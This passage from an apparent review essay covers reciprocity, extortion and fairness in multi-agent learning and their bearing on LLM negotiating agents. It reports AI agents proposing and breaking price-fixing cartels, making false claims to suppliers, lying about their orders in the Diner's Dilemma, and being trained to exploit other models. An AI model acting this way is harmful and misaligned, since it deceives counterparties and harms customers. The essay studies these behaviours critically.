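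The method assumes that the co-player's rewards resemble the agent's own, so the agent doesn't need to know them. Both players must have the same actions and be in the same kind of game, but their payoffs can differ. In one self-play test, one player had the running example's payoffs, while the other got 9 for exploiting, 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −4 for being exploited. The agents still learned to cooperate, because both players ranked the four outcomes in the same order. The assumption fails for a buyer and a seller, because a higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. A seller's agent that imagined itself in the buyer's place, using its own value function, would conclude that the buyer also wants a high price.

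Switching also helps less in games such as CleanUp-Lite, where coordination is the main difficulty.

### Rewarding reciprocity directly

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built reciprocity into the reward. They trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" learn only from their own reward. "Imitators" also receive an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator:

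extra reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand for each game. In Clean Up, for example, it was the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned from the river. In the other version, the imitator learned what niceness was by estimating how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own future reward. It then scored its own actions the same way. In Coins, it learned to give an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and a score near zero to everything else.

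The innovator soon learns that the imitators repeat whatever it does to them, so it has a selfish reason to behave well. In Clean Up and Harvest, groups of one innovator and four imitators earned much more than groups of five selfish agents. In Clean Up, the innovator regularly went to clean the river, and several imitators followed. When imitators copied the innovator's actions without matching its niceness, the results were no better than with selfish training.

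This cooperation depended on the imitators' responses. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a well-behaved innovator together without any imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon stopped cleaning.

Eccles and colleagues prefer this approach to shared reward, partly because of the risk of exploitation. But the designers have already decided that the imitators should reciprocate, so the imitators only learn how to do it. The extra reward is also highest whenever the two niceness scores match, even if both are low. The group therefore needs an innovator, seeking a higher reward of its own, to lead it to something better.

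The imitator that learns niceness assumes, like Morri and colleagues' agent, that both players face the same kind of game. It also reciprocated less sharply than Lerer and Peysakhovich's hand-written agent, which achieved nearly perfect cooperation in Coins. Eccles and colleagues think that switching between two distinct policies teaches the other player more clearly than gradual matching does.

### Learning from a mixture of partners

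Another approach keeps the agent's reward the same but changes which co-players it meets. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents with memory spanning many games in a row, so they can observe how a co-player changes as it learns. The agents don't need access to the co-player's policy, rewards or learning method.

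Against naive learners, these agents learned extortion, cooperating just enough to teach the other player to cooperate more than they did. When two such agents met, the pressure each put on the other led both to cooperate. Agents trained with a mixture of naive learners and agents like themselves therefore cooperated with each other. Agents trained only with others like themselves kept defecting, because none of them could watch a co-player learn and discover that its own behaviour influenced the co-player.

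Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the modelled learner is still close to the real co-player, and the agents cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, it mostly plans how to extort the modelled learner. Two LOLA agents that do this try to extort each other, and both end up with low rewards.

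*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* trained agents to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against fixed policies chosen at random. They had to work out what kind of partner they faced from 100 rounds of play, so they learned to adapt during a game. This made them open to extortion by other learners, and the pressure they put on each other again led to cooperation. When the researchers told the agents who their partner was, the agents no longer had to work it out and ended up defecting.

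An agent can learn to cooperate with its equals and still exploit naive learners. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* used a computer search to find a learning rule that would maximize an agent's lifetime payoff. In the final rounds of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, copies that used this rule cooperated with each other 99.8% of the time. When one faced a naive learner, the naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. Both results are good for an owner who cares only about its own payoff.

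The search relied partly on shared reward. In 40% of the initial training, copies of the agent played each other, and each received the average of their two rewards. The finished agent, however, learns only from its own experience and payoffs. In Coins, the search found nothing better than ordinary selfish learning, perhaps because the researchers allowed only a narrow range of rules.

The in-context study suggests that its approach should suit large language models, which already adapt to what they read and have seen many kinds of behaviour in training. These qualities aren't enough on their own, since Piche and colleagues' models had both and still drifted to defection. However, those models trained only against themselves or earlier versions of themselves, and the small agents also failed to cooperate when they met no other kinds of partner. A fairer test would be to train a language model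 on its own reward against a wide mix of other agents.

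## Does conditional cooperation hold up in groups, under noise and against extortion?

### Mistakes

A single accidental defection makes two tit-for-tat agents take turns exploiting each other, which lowers their average payoff in the running example from 3 to 2. *Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity* calls this a "death spiral".

A second mistake ends the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to constant mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a long game with rare, random mistakes, both agents cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time, and they alternate for the other half. Their average payoff is also 2, the same as if they chose by tossing coins.

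Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If it forgives a quarter of defections, a mistake leads to three retaliations on average before both agents cooperate again. A partner that always defects then gets 1.75 a round, still less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The forgiving agent's owner gets 0.75 against such a partner, compared with 1 if the agent always retaliated. An agent can't forgive too freely, though, because if it forgave two thirds of defections, constant defection would earn a partner as much as cooperation.

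García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe another way to restore cooperation after a mistake, called "win-stay, lose-shift". An agent using this rule repeats its last move if its payoff was 3 or 4 and changes it if its payoff was 0 or 1. If two agents use the rule and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, get 1 each, and switch back to cooperating.

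*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* analyses a version of tit-for-tat that makes amends. When the agent sees that it has defected by mistake, it plays the opposite of its partner's last move until both are cooperating again. The table shows the payoffs under each rule when both agents follow the same rule and the first defects by mistake in round 1. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff and then its partner's.

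| Round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat with amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **3** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **4** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

With amends, both agents get 5 in total over the first three rounds, so the victim loses no more than the agent that made the mistake. But an agent can only make amends for a mistake it knows about. If its partner misread a cooperative move as a defection, the agent has nothing to correct.

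Win-stay, lose-shift is weaker against defectors. It cooperates in every other round with a partner that always defects, so it earns an average of 0.5 per round while the defector earns 2.5. It also depends on the players moving at the same time. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when players take turns and sometimes make mistakes, agents that remember one round can sustain stable cooperation only if they act somewhat randomly after both have defected.

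An agent trained on shared reward handles mistakes better than any of these rules. In the running example it never retaliates, so a mistake affects only one round. But its owner loses 1 per round against a constant defector, compared with 0.25 for an owner whose agent forgives a quarter of defections.

### Extortion

A partner can also take advantage of an agent that responds sensibly to rewards and punishments. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average in the next round, for a net gain of 0.8. The agent receives 3 and gives up 0.6 on average, for a net gain of 2.4. However the partner plays, the long-run averages therefore satisfy

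agent's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

A partner that cares only about its own average does best to cooperate every time. It then gets 1.8 and the agent gets 3.4.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. They called them zero-determinant strategies because the relation holds when a determinant in the formula for those averages equals zero. With an extortionate strategy from this family, the agent's gain over mutual defection is a chosen multiple of its partner's. The partner gains nothing by remembering more of the past than the agent does.

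An extortioner must leave its partner some reason to cooperate. In the running example, an agent that never cooperates after a defection must return cooperation more than a third of the time, or its partner will lose by cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, using a temptation payoff of 5 and a multiple of five. In all ten runs they show, the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94.

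A tit-for-tat agent doesn't give in. It makes the two average payoffs equal, and the only equal averages that fit the extortioner's relation are 1 and 1, so both agents end up defecting. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might soften its demand, but if the extortioner's owner has fixed its strategy permanently, the other owner just loses 0.8 a round by refusing.

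People do give in to extortion to some extent. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the score for mutual cooperation.

Extortion works less well when extortioners also have to play each other. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied populations in which players copy strategies that score well, and found that generous zero-determinant strategies did best. A generous agent cooperates fully with a cooperator, and if cooperation breaks down, it loses more than its partner does. The table shows the long-run averages for the extortioner described above and an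 agent that forgives a quarter of defections.

| | Column extorts | Column is generous |
|---|---|---|
| **Row extorts** | 1, 1 | 2.09, 1.36 |
| **Row is generous** | 1.36, 2.09 | 3, 3 |

The extortioner outscores the generous agent when they meet, but an owner choosing between the two does better by sending the generous agent, whichever one the other owner sends. Two extortioners get stuck in mutual defection because neither will cooperate first.

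Stewart and Plotkin also worked out how generous an agent can be and still succeed. In a large population, it should lose at most about twice as much as its partner when cooperation breaks down. The agent in the table loses 1.8 times as much, which is within this limit. Their proof assumes that payoffs only weakly influence which strategies spread. In simulations that allowed every strategy with a memory of one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the successful generous strategies than chance would predict. Extortioners did well only in very small populations, where outscoring one opponent matters more.

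*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion can also succeed when the players come from two separate populations, in whichever population changes more slowly. A large platform that rarely updates its agent might be in this position with customers whose agents keep learning.

Agents trained on shared reward would not extort each other, but they have no defence against an extortioner. Cooperating with an extortioner produces a total of 5.2 a round and refusing produces 2, so an agent that maximises the sum gives in at once. A rival wouldn't need extortion, since it could defect every time and get 4 a round.

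### Drift

Conditional cooperation can also disappear while everyone is cooperating. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates earns exactly as much as tit-for-tat, so it can become more common by chance. García and Traulsen (2025) show this in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, using a simulated population of 20 with the payoffs of the running example. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, defectors can invade.

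Suppose games last ten rounds on average. Cooperators earn 30 from each other, whether or not they would retaliate against a defector. A rare defector earns 40 from an unconditional cooperator and 13 from a tit-for-tat agent. The defector does better than the cooperators once more than 17/27 (63%) of the population cooperates unconditionally.

García and van Veelen argue that no strategy is safe from this kind of indirect invasion if the game is likely to last long enough. For any equilibrium of the repeated game, some other strategy does equally well and lets a third invade. In their simulations, which again used the running example's payoffs, populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

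Cooperation can return the same way. Among constant defectors, an agent that defects first and then copies its partner does as well as the others and can spread by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds before copying its partner can then invade. It needs the second cooperative move because ordinary tit-for-tat would retaliate for the opening defection, and the two players would then alternate endlessly between cooperating and defecting.

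Owners may choose their agents more carefully than strategies are selected in these populations. An owner can test how its agent responds to defection and keep the ability to retaliate even if the agent never uses it. But watching for defectors may take resources, which owners can save by switching to unconditional cooperators while everyone behaves well. Win-stay, lose-shift offers some protection against this switch because, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes, it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident and gets a payoff of 4, it keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators no longer do as well as win-stay, lose-shift.

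Shared reward makes this problem worse. In the running example, a team-trained agent is an unconditional cooperator, so owners who choose such agents move the population towards the point where defectors can invade. Someone could prevent this by requiring every agent to train on the summed reward. García and Traulsen point out that giving all agents the same additional motive requires central control, and that whoever has such control could simply order agents to cooperate.

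### Free-riders in groups

In a group, withdrawing cooperation hurts bystanders as well as the free-rider. When an agent in the ten-player version of the running example stops cooperating to punish one free-rider, the free-rider and the eight agents that did nothing wrong each lose a third of a unit of reward per round. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* attributes the difficulty of cooperation in large groups partly to how little control one player has over the others.

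Mistakes also become more frequent as groups grow. If each agent makes a mistake in 1% of its moves, a pair has at least one mistake in about 2% of rounds and a group of ten in almost 10%. A group whose members cooperate only if everyone cooperated in the last round would soon stop cooperating.

Agents can avoid hurting bystanders if they can penalise the free-rider directly. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) built agents that fine each other. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It fines agents that take those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones, and gives up some of its own reward to do so. It fines an agent less often if the fines don't reduce that agent's defections.

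In one test, five agents could each contribute 1 to a pool that was tripled and split equally. A contributor got back 0.6 of its own contribution, so contributing left it 0.4 worse off. If each of the other four agents fines a free-rider more than 0.1, contributing becomes the better choice. Tang and colleagues varied how much reward an agent lost by punishing, and fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every value they tried. The method also worked in Coins and in a four-player game about clearing snow, where clearing a pile benefits everyone but deducts some reward from the agent that clears it.

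However, the researchers built the fining rule into these agents, which learned only how to behave in the rest of the game. When Tang and colleagues gave ordinary learners a punishing action to use as they liked, the learners mostly failed to cooperate. Punishment creates a second social dilemma, because fining a free-rider helps the whole group but reduces the punisher's own reward. An owner can therefore gain by sending an agent that contributes but leaves the fining to others.

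Punishers may also choose the wrong targets. García and Traulsen compare models of a group project that players can stay out of. If only cooperators can punish, and they can punish only defectors, cooperation is common. If anyone can punish anyone, including those who stay out, cooperation collapses. It recovers when those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. The effect of fines between agents thus depends heavily on who may impose them.

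Agents can also avoid free-riders by choosing their partners. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 selfish agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma. When partners were random, agents with many possible partners tended to end up defecting against each other. Letting agents choose partners based on the partners' past behaviour helped, because cooperators could find each other.

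Giving agents more information did not always help. Cooperation took longer to establish when agents saw records of five or ten moves instead of one. Defectors learned to pick out unconditional cooperators because their records show almost no defections, while those of agents that retaliate show some. Fewer than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation when agents saw a partner's identity along with only its last move. An agent trained on shared reward would also have almost no defections on its record, so defectors could learn to target it.

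Reputation extends partner choice and reciprocity to players who have never met. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, simulated 40,000 learning agents on a grid. Agents gained reputation by cooperating and lost it by defecting. Cooperation increased when agents with poor reputations experimented more and those with good reputations experimented less. It became almost universal when agents gave reputation a lot of weight.

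But Li and colleagues made reputation part of the reward, so critics could object that this changes the game, just as shared reward does. The objection fails if a good reputation brings its owner more business, because reputation is then part of the owner's payoff. In this model, though, the researchers simply chose how much weight to give reputation.

Agents must also agree on what deserves a good reputation. In another comparison by García and Traulsen, cooperation was high when every agent used the same rule for judging others. When the rules could vary and spread along with behaviour, they drifted and cooperation collapsed, because agents that behave alike earn the same payoff even if they judge others by different rules.

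Shared reward avoids harming bystanders, which can matter a lot in a group. Nine cooperators do better to tolerate one free-rider than to stop cooperating, as when one owner refuses to sign a contract. But tolerating every free-rider gives owners no reason to keep cooperating.

### Different ideas of fairness

Reciprocal agents that make no mistakes can still punish each other if they define cooperation differently, as some pairs did in the modified version of Coins. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, which reports that experiment, also describes a simpler game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Both get nothing unless they choose the same one. They could also toss a coin and both go to the concert it selects. The table gives each owner's expected payoff and three ways to judge the result.

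| | First owner | Second owner | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| **Stravinsky** | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| **Coin toss** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each option is best by one of the three standards, all of which treat the owners impartially. The product has an advantage over the sum when owners might exaggerate. If an owner multiplies all its rewards by ten, every product grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same.

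If one agent wants Bach, the other wants Stravinsky, and each responds to the other's choice by holding firm, both get 0 in every round. Occasional forgiveness doesn't solve this, because the agents disagree again in the next round. The same paper found that separately trained agents using LOLA, which takes a co-player's learning into account, cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They often failed in the concert game because different training runs had settled on different concerts.

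The disagreement doesn't arise in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players have the same payoffs, because mutual cooperation is best by all three standards. Much of the evidence for conditional cooperation comes from games like this, so reciprocal agents may do worse in negotiations between unequal parties than that evidence suggests.

Training both agents on the same sum would lead them to choose Bach. The second owner would then get 1, although it could have had 2 under another reasonable standard. The owners would also have to agree on the sum before training, which may be just as hard as agreeing on a concert.

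### Meetings between strangers

Reciprocity requires knowing how the other agent has behaved and having later rounds in which to respond. In a single round against a stranger, tit-for-tat always cooperates. This makes it as easy to exploit as an agent that cooperates unconditionally, so a selfish owner would send a defector instead.

Repeated dealings can come close to this if an agent has many possible partners. Suppose an agent gives the next round a weight of 0.99, meets a random partner each time, and remembers only its own dealings with each one. If it defects, the victim can retaliate only when they meet again. The threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile with up to 198 possible partners. Beyond that, the next meeting is too far off, and a selfish agent does better to defect.

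Shared records can remove this limit by letting strangers respond to how an agent treated others. García and Traulsen quote the saying that direct reciprocity needs "a face" and reputation needs "a name". Software agents can change their names easily, so a record is of little use unless it is tied to an owner who can't start again under a new name. Two companies that deal with each other through thousands of short-lived agents could keep such records and reciprocate as companies.

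Shared reward can still produce cooperation between strangers who have no record to consult and won't meet again, because a team-trained agent doesn't need a future benefit to cooperate. But if the other agent is selfish, the team-trained agent's owner has no later round in which to recover the loss. A binding contract could protect that owner by attaching a payment to the single move, if the two sides have time to agree on the contract and someone can enforce it.

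## What follows for AI agents that act for different owners?

Agents with different owners already deal with each other, mostly to buy and sell things. Walmart uses language-model agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), and software from other companies negotiates with suppliers for Boeing and BP. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes automated tools on Facebook Marketplace that answer price inquiries and draft offers to several buyers at once. Consumers are starting to use agents too. In *Agentic AI*, Mousicos (2026) takes the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that people want agents to shop for them, but adds that retailers may not want agents on their sites.

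Haggling over a price is not in itself a social dilemma, because every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. The dilemma comes from tactics that help one side but reduce the pair's combined gain, such as holding out for a better price until the deal collapses. Shared online services are closer to a textbook social dilemma. Piche and colleagues mention that so many crawlers collecting training data for language models downloaded from small code-hosting websites at once that they knocked some offline. Each crawler's owner gained by downloading more, but when a site went down, none of them could download from it.

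### Better and worse agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without a person approving any of them.

Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

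The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. An owner may therefore keep using an agent that regularly loses to others. The market was friendly, with volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic expects agents to face very different incentives when they deal with companies.

### Agents trained to exploit other agents

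A competitor can also train its agent against the model that another owner uses. Piche and colleagues trained small selfish models that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game. In one recorded conversation, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its partner was lying about whose hand won. Such training is cheap. The single run against GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in access fees.

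Both of the exploited models ran at low reasoning effort. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a fixed seller. The buyer had a private budget and the seller a private cost, and the buyer's reward for a deal was

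(budget − price) / (budget − cost),

which is its share of the amount the two sides had to divide. The trained buyer then negotiated with GPT-5.4 as the seller, a model it had never met. It captured 0.41 of the available amount, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 played the buyer too. The paper gives these figures both as averages over all negotiations and as averages over completed deals, which can't both be right because some negotiations failed. If they describe completed deals, the averages over all negotiations are about 0.31 and 0.17, so the trained buyer still did much better.

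The trained buyer's owner gained, but the buyer and seller together lost. The trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of its negotiations with GPT-5.4, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer, even though both sides could have benefited from a deal. Liu and colleagues did not train a seller in the same way. If they had, two tough negotiators might have failed to agree even more often, as the buyer did early in training when its opening offers were very low. Each owner would then have a reason to send a tough agent, and both might end up with less.

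### One objective inside the team, another outside

Suppose a retailer has one agent that manages stock, one that plans deliveries and one that buys from suppliers. The retailer can train all three on its total profit, because it keeps whatever they earn. But it should not include the suppliers' profits in that reward unless it has a contract to share them. The buying agent therefore needs one objective for dealing with the retailer's other agents and another for dealing with suppliers. It also has to tell them apart, because an outsider could easily fool an agent that has learned to rely on every message from its team.

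Piche and colleagues found that training language models on their own reward, the obvious choice for dealing with other owners' agents, made them greedy even with copies of themselves. Reciprocal training is a better starting point when the agents will meet again.

The details of a selfish reward also matter. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), an agent received zero reward both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one. Reinforcement learning with this reward made the agent less selective about which deals it accepted. Liu and colleagues penalized their buyer −1 for offering more than its budget, and it almost stopped doing so. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also warns that an agent trained against one fixed opponent may learn tricks that work only on that opponent, and proposes training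 against many models or earlier versions of the agent.

Written instructions may not be enough to change how an agent bargains. In Project Deal, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession. The agents' individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this knowledge to get better deals.

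### Testing agents with the partners they will meet

An agent can score well in self-play but do badly with others. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play the Diner's Dilemma for ten rounds. The diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal that the others will help pay for. Before ordering, each agent announced what it would choose, but it could then order something else. The table gives average payoffs per round. In the mixed groups, the lone agent announced first.

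| Group | Lone agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Five Llama 4 Maverick agents** | – | 2.99 |
| **Five GPT-5.2 agents** | – | 2.00 |
| **One Llama, four GPT-5.2** | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| **One Llama, four Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| **One Claude Opus 4.6, four GPT-5.2** | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In self-play, Llama came close to the 3.00 that agents get when all of them order cheap meals. It did worse against other models, which announced cheap orders and then ordered expensive meals after Llama had ordered a cheap one. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made Llama's payoffs even worse. An evaluator who looked only at the self-play result would miss this and choose Llama over GPT-5.2.

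Shi and colleagues found much smaller differences in their five other games, so a mixed group does not always harm the more trusting model. They recommend testing the actual combination of models before deploying it. Stronger models have appeared since, which is another reason to repeat such tests.

A single score also cannot describe how cooperative a model is. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt were biased towards cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in one-move dilemmas. These results are compatible because a selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate when the game repeats.

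An owner needs to know how its agent performs with selfish partners, with unfamiliar cooperative partners, and with partners that learn. To test it against partners that learn, an evaluator can freeze the agent and train a new selfish one against it, as Piche and colleagues did. The evaluator should report the owner's payoff separately from the partner's, because a total would hide exploitation. It should also report the effects on people outside the deal.

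### Identity, records and enforcement

Reciprocity between agents that change partners depends on reliable identities. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, warns that one attacker can create many identities to manipulate a reputation system, for example by trading with itself. Agents may also exploit such a system without being told to. In the simulated markets of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), seller agents targeted timing weaknesses, such as the early rounds before buyers' feedback had any effect. A marketplace could respond by tying records to owners and asking new sellers for a deposit.

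The records also have to cover the right behaviour. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both at first promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were honestly announcing expensive orders. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. A record of kept promises would have made them look like excellent partners, even though they never cooperated.

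An agent's records may not carry over from one marketplace to another. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes many competing standards for agents and their payments, and predicts that no single one will win.

Strangers who meet only once can still cooperate through a mediator, one of the arrangements that Tewolde and colleagues tested. A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for any agent that asks, following a plan that everyone can see in advance. Suppose the mediator in the running example cooperates for both players if both delegate to it and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 3 by delegating and 1 by defecting; otherwise, both choices bring the same payoff. A selfish owner therefore never loses by letting its agent delegate instead of defecting. Navigation apps could similarly coordinate the routes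 of drivers who follow their directions.

Mediation and contracts worked best in those experiments, while repeating the game produced much less cooperation when agents kept changing partners. Mediation doesn't require the agents to have met before or to pay each other. But both owners have to trust the mediator's operator, and the mediator has to be able to make the agents' moves for them.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

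When two companies sell the same thing, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection, so customers are better off if the companies defect.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, had three of them run competing vending machines in a simulation. Reece (2026) quotes an account of how one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved. All three models paid $1.50 for a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol broke its promise by cutting its own price to $2.14, though this meant its customers paid a cent less than the agreed minimum.

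Reciprocity could have held this cartel together. Suppose that customers always choose the cheapest machine and divide themselves equally when prices are the same. A seller that keeps to $2.15 earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or about 22 cents per bottle sold in the whole market. By undercutting, it earns 64 cents on every bottle. But if the other two respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing afterwards. With a weight of δ on the next round, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

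21.7/(1 − δ) ≥ 64,

or when δ is at least about 0.66. Sellers that can change their prices every day would easily meet this condition. The same patience and the same threat of retaliation that protect a fishery can therefore protect a cartel.

Training the sellers on their shared profits would make things worse for customers, because no seller would gain by undercutting the others. Adding the customers' payoffs to the total would only partly help, because a higher price moves money from customers to sellers and changes the total only if it stops some customers from buying.

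Models form cartels in simulations often enough to make collusion a practical concern. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, every model tested used a chat channel to agree on minimum prices in simulated auctions, although nobody had suggested it. The behaviour varies between models, and Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier Claude models had, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) points out that results from a simulation don't prove that a model would do the same in a real business.

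Institutions that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. For example, public price records let buyers compare sellers, but they also let a cartel see immediately when a member undercuts the agreed price. *SoK* adds that collusion in ordinary language is harder to detect than collusion between older trading programs, which needed an explicit protocol.

Contracts have an advantage over reciprocity because courts can enforce an agreement to deliver goods and refuse to enforce one to fix prices. Reciprocal agents can do either without a court, so a regulator has to watch what they do. A marketplace could make this easier by showing buyers records of a seller's reliability while limiting what competing sellers' agents can say to each other.

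### Does an agent owe anything to the other side?

Much of the research on negotiating agents assumes that they should serve only their owners. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* describes them as direct representatives of a firm and counts settling for a thin margin as a loss to the firm. Liu and colleagues use the term "artificial empathy" for the concessions that models made to a seller who begged for a higher price. On this view, an agent fails at its job if it gives away its owner's money out of concern for the other side, which has its own agent to look after its interests.

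The law governing human agents is less one-sided. In the United States and Britain, agents owe loyalty to the people they act for, but following orders is no defence to fraud. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side on a client's behalf. Under the official comments, a statement about what price a party would accept ordinarily isn't a statement of material fact.

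AI agents aren't legal persons, so these duties don't bind them directly, but the distinction is useful. In one negotiation, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer had a budget of $56 and told the seller it could go no higher than $30. A human negotiator could probably say this without breaking the lawyers' rule. In Andon Labs' tests, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. This claim is much harder to excuse because it concerns an outside fact on which the supplier might rely.

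An owner gives up less by forbidding its agent to lie or fix prices than by making it give weight to the other side's payoff. An honest agent can still keep its budget secret and refuse a bad offer, whereas an agent trained on shared reward gives way whenever this raises the total reward. But honesty doesn't remove the dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the selfish agents reported their hands truthfully in self-play and then claimed all the coins.

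A stronger duty would require agents to give some weight to the other side's interests. One argument for it is that some people will have weaker agents and won't know that they are losing. Tewolde and colleagues object that this approach depends on users or developers choosing to make their agents considerate. An owner who can get a better price with a less considerate agent has a reason to switch.

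Loyalty to an owner can include concern for others. One employee in Project Deal told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. An agent that bargained with them for every dollar would have served him badly. But most owners in a commercial market will probably not ask their agents to show this concern. The seller's agent agreed to $38 for the folding bike, but a buyer whose agent had to look after the seller's interests might have paid more. Few buyers would choose such an agent unless the law or the marketplace required everyone to use one.
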